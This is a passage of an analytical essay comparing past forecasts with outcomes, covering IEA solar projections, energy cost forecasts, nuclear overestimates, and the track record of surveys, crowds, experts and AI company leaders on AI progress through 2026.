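The table compares the outlooks with later installations. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The 2010 figures come from the German broadcaster DW, pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* and the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*.

| Edition | What the IEA projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
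| 2010 | 85 GW of solar in total by the end of 2017 | 400 GW |
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | passed in January 2015 |
| 2010 | 294 GW in total by 2030 | passed by 2016 |
| 2016 | yearly additions falling back to the 2014 level, about 40 GW | 97 GW added in 2017 |
| 2018 | yearly additions of around 100 GW for two decades | 593 GW added in 2024 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | yearly additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040 | 593 GW added in 2024 |

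The 2010 projection for 2017 was too low by a factor of almost five. The last row is the most surprising. The net-zero scenario describes what the world would have to build to eliminate its net emissions by 2050, and within two years actual installations had almost reached the highest rate the scenario ever required.

In a 2025 study, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland checked every edition of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. They report in pv magazine that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those of renewable electricity, especially solar, were far too low. They favour an energy system that runs entirely on renewables, so they have a stake in the finding. But Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, read their data independently and agreed about both solar and total demand.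 Pielke also noted that the 2006 to 2008 editions projected a huge rise in coal power, and that the agency had cut this projection substantially by 2010.

### Growth that always stops next year

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, has for years updated a chart comparing actual solar additions with those projected in each edition of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Actual additions climb steeply, while each projection stays nearly flat from its starting point. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that the agency moved the starting point up to the latest figure each year but hardly changed the shape of the projection, so the rapid growth in additions was projected to stop immediately.

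Flat additions are a "no change" forecast for annual installations. Total capacity still rises by the same amount every year, so the projection looks like growth on a chart of the total, but the industry that makes the panels would have to stop expanding.

Koomey finds this inconsistent with what the agency knew about costs. The price of solar panels has fallen by 20% to 25% each time the total number ever made has doubled. If the world had 400 GW at the end of 2017 and added 100 GW a year for 20 years, the total would grow sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings, and panels would cost about half as much. Annual demand would have to stay flat despite the lower price. Koomey adds that if policy alone had driven the earlier growth, keeping those policies should have kept the growth going.

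Energi og Klima describes how the model could produce such a result. The staff assumed high costs for solar, so the model treated it as uncompetitive and added only as much as government policy required. Because the model added little, solar's projected costs fell slowly and it stayed uncompetitive in later years. The model also used one yearly curve for each region's electricity demand, so it left out the sunny hours and the types of customer for which solar was already the cheapest choice. The agency added an hourly model in 2016.

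In 2014 Erik Sauar, a co-founder of the solar manufacturer REC, criticised the 2013 edition, according to the trade magazine PES. He objected that the agency's analysis put the cost of large solar plants at more than twice that of the alternatives, while power companies in the United States, Chile, South Africa and India were signing contracts for solar power at prices competitive with new coal and gas plants. Sauar had a commercial interest in saying so, but anyone could check the signed contracts.

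### Testing the agency's defence

After the 2018 edition of its outlook, the IEA answered its critics in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* Solar additions had grown by 27% a year over five years. If that continued, the agency calculated, the world would add over 200 GW in 2020 and over 2,100 GW in 2030, more than six times the capacity of all power plants built in 2015. The existing policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW a year. The agency also argued that falling costs did not guarantee growth. Onshore wind had become about 30% cheaper than large solar plants, yet annual wind additions fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017.

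These arguments were reasonable, and they are easy to test because the agency named the rival forecast before anyone knew the outcome. The table starts from the 97 GW added in 2017. The actual figures for 2020 and 2025 come from PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021) and the consultancy DNV.

| | Additions stay at 97 GW | Additions grow 27% a year | Actual |
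|---|---|---|---|
| Added in 2020 | 97 GW | 199 GW | about 135 GW |
| Added in 2024 | 97 GW | 517 GW | 593 GW |
| Total by the end of 2025 | 1,180 GW | 3,030 GW | over 3,000 GW |

The flat line was closer to the 2020 figure, so a scorer in 2021 would have judged the agency's forecast more accurate. Four years later the flat line was wrong by a factor of six and the trend by 13%. The close match in the last row is partly luck, since the trend overshot at first and undershot later. The result also depends on the period used to calculate the trend. Creutzig (2017), in *Guest Post*, puts the average growth of total solar capacity between 1998 and 2010 at 38% a year. Extending that rate from 2017 gives about 5,300 GW in 2025, which is far too high.

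The agency's other defence is that its scenarios assume stated policies, so an underestimate may only mean that governments later did more. This explains part of the error. In 2008 China set a solar target of 1.8 GW for 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised that target to 105 GW. A model restricted to the policies of 2008 could not have included the higher target.

But policy cannot be the whole explanation. Governments did less than the climate-target scenarios required, so policy alone would have made those scenarios too high. They were too high for nuclear power, which Pielke finds has trailed every such scenario since 2010, but solar grew faster than they projected. De Vos and de Jager noticed in 2014 that the climate-target scenarios were a better guide to the growth of wind, and to a lesser extent of solar, than the central scenario that governments were reading.

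The IEA's five-year market reports are another test of its record, because they are forecasts rather than scenarios. Evans (2016), in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, found the same pattern in them. Each report forecast that annual additions would fall in the first year and then stay level, although actual additions had risen every year for a decade. In 2016 the agency forecast 134 GW of new renewable capacity for 2017, but solar and onshore wind alone came to 141 GW.

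By then the agency had begun to publish an "accelerated case", with 29% more capacity than its main forecast, in case the main forecast was wrong again. Evans also made the best point in the agency's favour. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, so yearly additions must stop growing at some time, and a forecast that they are about to stop will eventually be right if it is repeated every year.

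### Other forecasters and the revisions since 2020

Forecasts from commercial analysts, who risk losing customers if they mislead them, were also too low. PV Tech reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to top out at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. Installations passed that level in 2020, despite the pandemic, and were nearly five times as high in 2024. BloombergNEF, a research firm, forecast in 2019 that the world would install 124 to 157 GW in 2021. Early in 2021 it raised the range to 160 to 209 GW, entirely above its earlier one.

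Even campaigners for solar power underestimated it. RenewEconomy's *Graph of the Day* shows that only the most aggressive projections, such as Greenpeace's, came close to actual growth, and Creutzig finds that Greenpeace's scenarios from 2007 to 2010 were still too low. Differences in the assumed growth rate compound quickly, so capacity grows to 5.7 times its starting level in ten years at 19% a year, but to 25 times at 38%. Because the IEA, the consultancies and the campaigners all forecast too little growth, an average of their forecasts would also have been too low. Creutzig adds that modellers often calibrate their work to the IEA's scenarios, which is one way separate teams can come to share an error.

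The agency has since raised its forecasts sharply. Its forecast for new renewable capacity from 2022 to 2026 rose from 1,092 GW in the 2020 market report to 1,496 GW a year later and about 1,920 GW in 2022 (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years*). The agency attributed the last increase to high fuel prices and to new policies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In its 2024 outlook, solar generation quadruples by 2030 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030*).

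In 2025 the IEA slightly cut its forecast of new renewable capacity by 2030, to 4,600 GW. Its *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* (2025) attributes the cut mainly to the early end of US tax incentives, which lowered expected American growth by almost half, and to China's switch from fixed prices to auctions. Projections based on stated policies can therefore be too high as well as too low.

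The IEA's 2025 projections again show annual solar additions staying flat, but from a starting point six times higher than in 2017. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expects additions of about 600 GW in 2025, then a slight slowdown until 2028. pv magazine also reported that the 2025 outlook has additions averaging 540 GW a year to 2035. The agency has more evidence for a slowdown than it had in 2018, because grid operators in more countries now have to switch off surplus solar and wind power, and electricity prices sometimes fall below zero. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, by contrast, expect annual additions to reach 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030.

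### Experts against cost trends

The solar record lets us compare an institution's forecasts with what happened, but not with the forecasts of specialists who answered the same question. Forecasts of energy costs allow a closer comparison. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) covers six energy technologies for which researchers had earlier asked specialists for probabilities of future costs. It makes model-based forecasts from the data available at various past dates and checks both sets against actual costs in 2019.

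The rivals were four statistical models built on two rules. Wright's law ties cost to experience. If *x* is the total amount ever built, cost is proportional to

*x*⁻ᵇ,

so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. A fall of 23% per doubling, Creutzig's figure for solar panels, means that *b* is about 0.38. Moore's law ties cost to time and has it fall by a constant percentage every year. The two agree as long as the total grows at a steady rate. If building slows, Wright's law predicts slower cost reductions and Moore's law does not.

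The models' middle estimates were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges, meant to contain the actual cost 90% of the time, also contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. Six technologies are a small sample, and progress in one energy technology often goes with progress in another, so this is less convincing than five independent results would be. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the researchers' warning that some experts' ranges did contain the actual cost and that models will not necessarily do better in general.

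For five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts from both experts and models were higher than the actual cost, so averaging the two would not have helped much.

Wind power shows that the trend models' advantage is not reliable. In 2015 researchers asked specialists how far wind costs would fall. By 2019 onshore wind had become about a third cheaper, a bigger fall than the median specialist had predicted even for a low-cost scenario given a 10% chance. Forecasts based on past learning rates would have done no better. Onshore wind had typically become 10% to 20% cheaper with each doubling of capacity, but between 2014 and 2019 the fall was 35% to 46% per doubling. The specialists who came closest had predicted lower costs and given wider ranges. In 2020 a similar panel expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half what the first panel had predicted for that year.

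Forecasts may improve if researchers ask experts about things they can judge better than prices. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked specialists how complex a technology's components were and how far builders had to customise them. They then estimated the likely rate of cost reduction from the record of similar technologies. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, it gave ranges that overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

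### Nuclear power and the opposite error

*The gravity of status quo* (2020), a review of the IEA's methods, argues that the agency's World Energy Outlook has a bias towards the present that favours fossil fuels. Teske, in *IEA World Energy Outlook*, finds that projections in the 2000 to 2020 editions were too low for renewables and too high for nuclear power and carbon capture. A bias towards the present does not easily explain the error on carbon capture, which is hardly an established technology. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also overestimated carbon capture, as well as hydrogen.

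The largest official error of this kind was the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1974 forecast that the world would have more than 3,000 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. It had about 350 GW. Planners had extended the past growth in electricity use, much as the IEA's critics wanted it to extend the growth of solar. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, which would have made it six times as large in 2000 as in 1973, but it only roughly doubled. Reactors also became slower and more expensive to build, and power companies cancelled many of their orders.

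In a 1976 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Amory Lovins, a physicist and critic of nuclear power, dissented from conventional projections that the United States would use around 160 quadrillion British thermal units of energy in 2000. He sketched a path on which it would use about 95 quadrillion, and actual use was just under 100 quadrillion. On the same path, small-scale renewable sources would supply about a third of that energy by 2000, and total use would fall steadily afterward. In fact, those sources supplied less than a tenth, and total use stayed close to the same level. Total demand was the figure on which official forecasters most needed correcting, but Lovins's accuracy on it was partly luck, because he was describing what the country could choose, as the IEA does in its climate-target scenarios.

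The US Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical arm, has both overestimated and underestimated the growth of solar power. In 1990 it expected solar to supply nearly 0.7% of American electricity by 2010, but the actual share was 0.07%. In 2010 it expected 0.03% by 2035, but the share had reached 1.3% by 2016. The Breakthrough Institute, which reviewed the old outlooks, found that the agency had since become optimistic again.

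Institutions therefore err in both directions, and their forecasts do not always stay close to the present. The 1974 nuclear projection, for example, showed a very large change. Official figures seem to follow what governments and power companies have committed to, which was reactors in 1974 and only modest amounts of solar in 2010. The kind of technology may matter as well. Factories make solar panels by the million and get better at it, whereas builders put up reactors a few at a time, often to new designs. There are too few cases to separate these two explanations. A government that had concluded from the solar record that official outlooks are too cautious, and had doubled every figure in them, would have made the nuclear projections even worse.

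## AI progress: the record of surveys, crowds and individual specialists

Forecasters of AI, like forecasters of solar power, have usually underestimated progress. Most of the researchers, paid crowds and superforecasters who gave a figure for tests of mathematics, language and programming expected slower progress than occurred. But robots have improved more slowly than researchers expected in 2016, and some famous specialists predicted too early that AI would replace human workers.

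### The researchers' dates from 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues asked 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would be able to do various tasks, and 352 answered. For six of the tasks, the table shows when AI would have an even chance of success, according to their combined forecast.

| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
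|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | about 2022 | No robot could do this by then |
| Write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list | about 2024 | AI systems could do this by 2021 |
| Translate as well as an amateur who is fluent in both languages | 2024 | AI systems could do this by 2024 at the latest |
| Write a high-school essay that earns good marks | 2026 | AI systems could do this by early 2023 |
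| Drive a truck | 2027 | Driverless trucks began carrying freight on a Texas route in 2025 |
| Win the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | about 2050 | In 2025 a model from DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems |

AI wrote good essays about three years earlier than the surveyed researchers had forecast and reached a winning Putnam score about 25 years earlier, while the laundry robot came later than forecast. The errors fit Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, can be easy to automate, while tasks people find easy, such as handling objects, can be very difficult to automate. Averaging the 352 answers could not correct these errors because most of the researchers made the same mistake.

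Grace's team also asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2016 respondents gave an even chance by 2061, and a new sample in 2022 gave 2060. In 2023, 2,778 researchers gave 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the forecast moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Its predecessor, GPT-3, was released between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but the combined forecast moved by only a year over that period.

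The 2023 respondents put the full automation of every occupation at 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. They expected machines to beat people at every task by 2047, which is 69 years sooner, although occupations consist of tasks and such machines could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that changing the wording of a question, but not the definition, can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 estimate is therefore better evidence of which way researchers' opinions are moving than of when such machines will arrive.

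Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Between 2016 and 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, increased its radiology staff by about 55%. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that his prediction had been about analysing images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

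Hinton's advice depended on two forecasts, one about software and an unstated one about demand for radiologists, who also talk to other doctors, choose which scans to take and perform procedures. A country that had followed his advice would have had too few radiologists even if the software had arrived on time.

### Two forecasts from August 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks, or fixed sets of test problems, by each June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system at the time scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level.

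For June 2022, the contestants predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, and the contestants had considered scores that high very unlikely, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. Their forecasts were closer for video recognition, which improved somewhat faster than they expected, and for resistance to deliberately misleading images, which improved somewhat more slowly. Researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed, so a one-day delay would have made the MATH forecast look far better. The contestants' median MATH forecast for June 2025 was also too low, at 52%. By then, the best models scored about 97% on a sample of the MATH problems.

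Better forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record and a particular interest in AI. The team gave the best system only about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50.3% in 2026, but AI reached that score in 2022.

Machine learning researchers had registered no forecasts, but Steinhardt thinks most would have done worse than the contestants. In 2021 he was surprised that the contestants expected a score above 50% on MATH by 2025, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. Someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. This evidence is anecdotal, and the researchers had not been paid to think their opinions through.

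Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's contestants had an extra month of information, including Steinhardt's forecast, but their MMLU forecasts were again far too low. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by AI experts in a separate tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, then Hypermind.

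That ranking rests on two questions, and Steinhardt, who drew it up, was one of the competitors. The tournament's participants had not forecast 2023, so he judged their 2024 forecasts against Metaculus's later ones. Forecasts from Metaculus, which he ranked first, were therefore used to grade two of the groups below it. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty a contestant could express. The right answer for MATH depended on whether systems were allowed to run their own calculations. A system that could do so soon scored 84.3%, compared with 69.6% for the best system that could not.

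A reader of Steinhardt's article who had entered both contests said they skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did. Other readers disagreed about whether insiders should use such knowledge in a forecasting contest. If insiders keep quiet, as confidentiality agreements require, a public crowd lacks the most useful evidence about the next year of progress.

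Daniel Kokotajlo took a different approach in the same month, writing a year-by-year story of AI in his essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. More than a year before ChatGPT, it described training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, models that reason better when they write out intermediate steps, and American controls on exports of advanced chips. It predicted some developments too late and others too early. Kokotajlo expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected censorship and AI-written propaganda to have split the internet into separate territories by 2026, which has happened much less than he described.

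Kokotajlo's essay is the most impressive early forecast by an individual, but it is hard to score because it gave few probabilities and people remember it because so much of it came true. Many of its correct details also follow from one assumption, that larger language models would keep getting more capable, so they are not independent successes. However, most other forecasters had got that assumption wrong, so Kokotajlo's later forecasts deserve more attention.

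### Specialists against superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The groups were not typical of their professions. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion beneath it, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about advanced AI.

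By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four concerned AI's results on difficult tests. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

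| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each outcome is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. Always answering 50% would have earned a better score of 0.25. The same advance in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one forecasting failure than to four separate ones.

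Two individuals had publicly forecast the Olympiad result a few months before the tournament. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave about an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, almost the same as the experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that AI could advance abruptly, gave at least 16%, nearly twice the experts' figure. All of them thought the event unlikely, so the result favours Yudkowsky only modestly.

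The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI may reflect a better understanding of it or simply more optimism about new technology.

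Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the field to roughly the 84th percentile. An organiser would therefore have gained much more accuracy by taking the median than by choosing the right kind of forecaster.

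Even the median did not beat trend extrapolation, and only weak evidence suggested that it beat a "no change" forecast. Individuals beat neither, although they did far better than educated members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules. On the AI questions, however, "no change" would have failed completely.

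The institute had also hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100.

### Forecasts of the year 2025

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 people did. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, a model that OpenAI announced during the survey.

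| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |
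| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This crowd forecast benchmark results much more accurately than Hypermind's had. Its members were forecasting only a year ahead, could see steep recent trends and already expected AI to advance quickly. Members who expected machines to beat people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

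The large error was on revenue. Many respondents expected the three companies' revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The starting figure was partly out of date, since revenue was nearer $6.4 billion by the end of 2024, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third of the 421, made the same mistake. She reported in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

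Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own official ratings of the risks from its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. They doubted that AI could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The score also depended on when OpenAI chose to raise the ratings.

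### The expert panel's first results

LEAP's questions cover the widest range of subjects, from electricity use to new drugs, but most will stay open until 2027, 2030 or 2040. AI has already reached, or nearly reached, two LEAP milestones, on software tasks and on ForecastBench, well ahead of the median forecasts.

The clearest miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In a survey that ended on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. A reader pointed out that the test then had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, whereas the four previous leaders had solved one each, covering three different problems in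 total. A few lucky solutions can therefore change the score a great deal, but the forecast question counts the highest score, so a later failure cannot lower it.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would, among other things, outperform any human software engineer. Respondents had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose the rapid description in 2030. A respondent should answer 23% whether they were certain of that share or merely thought it the most likely one, so the answer doesn't give the probability of rapid progress. The institute has since rewritten the finding as a forecast of the panel's vote, but anyone who quotes the original version still presents a predicted vote share as the probability of rapid progress.

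In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again asked its panel how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the previous year, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which brought it close to the experts'. The public's answers hardly changed, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

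### A Millennium Prize Problem

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's AI model Claude had done much of the work. The hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In August and September 2025 LEAP had asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the seven or substantially help to do so. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

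The 2040 figure implies a probability for November 2026 if the chance is the same every year. The survey closed about 15.3 years before the end of 2040. If *h* is the yearly chance of success, the chance of no success in that time is

(1 − *h*)^15.3 = 0.4,

which makes *h* about 5.8%. The proof came about 1.2 years after the survey, and the chance of success by then was

1 − (1 − 0.058)^1.2 ≈ 7%.

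Judging by its figures, the panel seems to have expected even less at first. A constant yearly chance would give about 13% by the end of 2027 and 27% by 2030, both higher than its median answers. Calculating from the panel's 10% for 2027 instead gives about 5% by November 2026.

The proof is a surprise by either calculation, but one surprise is weak evidence that a panel is badly calibrated. If experts correctly gave 7% to each of 20 unrelated events, there would be a 77% chance of at least one happening, and commentators would naturally discuss that one. A fair test would include all the panel's answers, including those on hiring, electricity and investment.

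The proof favours the panel's optimists over its pessimists. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. By the same calculation, a forecast of 81% implies only about a 12% chance by November 2026, and a forecast of 30% implies about 3%. An official who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now favour the higher one by roughly four to one.

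The question's resolution may also reward people who did not foresee the proof. It requires a report from the Clay institute that a solution exists, and if AI only assisted, a majority of five specialists must agree that its part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require at least two years to pass after publication before the institute will consider a solution, so the 2027 question will probably resolve as "No". If respondents allowed for this delay, their 60% by 2040 meant a 60% chance of a proof by 2038, and the implied chance by November 2026 rises slightly, to about 8%.

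In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP and had read the rules, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2030 figure was twice the median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that the company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating. A rival company proved the Riemann hypothesis four months after the later of Hassabis's two dates.

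Specialists closer to the problems were less hopeful. In June 2025 the Clay institute's president said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to the problems. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had improved a known result about the zeros of the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis, raising a lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. That may still be right about those techniques, but a reader in August would hardly have guessed that the company would have a proof three months later.

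### Company leaders and other named forecasters

The heads of AI companies have given some of the earliest dates. In December 2024 Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but it did not. Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecast in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence during President Trump's second term. The last two deadlines have not passed.

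In his best-known short-range forecast, Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September it was not doing so across the software industry, but in October Amodei said that it was at Anthropic and some of its customers. The forecast was wrong as stated because it covered code in general, although it described the companies he knew best.

AI company leaders who are raising money gain from predicting early dates for human-level AI, and their employees may not share those predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* finds that forecasts from its industry experts, some of whom work for the leading AI companies, seldom differ from those of its academics and policy specialists by more than chance would explain. All of these groups expect slower progress than the companies' leaders do. On the benchmark questions settled so far, the leaders'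 expectation of fast progress was closer to the truth than the panel's median, even though the leaders' dates for human-level AI were often too early.

Some named forecasters track their own record. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among its predictions from 2018 to 2024, a success rate of 53% if partial hits count as misses. Its ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, a success rate of 20% or 70% depending on whether partial hits count. The predictions are self-graded and carry no probabilities, but most concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, so 53% is better than it looks.

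*Hurtling through 2026* grades ten personal forecasts and had marked one as wrong by August. That forecast was about whether AI could play Pokémon or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old, and by June two Claude models had each completed a Pokémon game. All ten forecasts have stated probabilities and the same deadline, so their calibration can be partly checked in January 2027, but ten questions are too few to distinguish skill from luck.

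FutureSearch, which tracks changes in named researchers' forecast dates, found that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions and that those who do rarely update them. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who are exceptions, moved their dates for artificial general intelligence later during 2025 and earlier again in the first months of 2026, and in August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. Forecasters responding to news would be expected to revise in both directions, since those who always revise the same way could have anticipated the change. Because the dates move so often, an official who relies on them needs the latest version and the reasons for the last change.

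## AI progress: what official and learned panels have said

Learned societies and governments have convened panels on AI since 2008, and their reports contain dozens of statements about the future. Few of these statements have a date and almost none has a probability, whereas surveys and named forecasters have given numbers that can be checked. A grader has to decide what a panel meant before deciding whether it was right, and two fair graders could easily disagree.

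### The sceptics of 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society, convened a panel of prominent researchers on AI's long-term future. AAAI asked them to consider the "nature and timing" of possible successes, including computers that match or surpass human abilities. The panelists talked by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the discussions in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panelists were sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about large-scale loss of control of AI. The summary gives no dates for the successes AAAI asked about.

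The panelists suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but Horvitz and Selman did not give the reasons. They mentioned that AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. If disappointing progress was the main reason scientists felt comfortable, that reason no longer applies.

Neither event had happened by December 2026, so the sceptics have not been wrong so far. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the same outcome would not have surprised someone who gave each event a 30% chance of happening by then.

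A second group of panelists considered nearer-term problems and did better. They knew of no criminals or hostile governments using AI for harm, but thought that future malware might use machine learning and that people should prepare for it. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using AI. A third group discussed machines that appear to care about their users, and "AI companion" apps now have tens of millions of users. The panelists deserve credit for naming these developments, although they said only that malware "might" use machine learning, which would not have been wrong if no such malware had appeared.

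### A city in 2030

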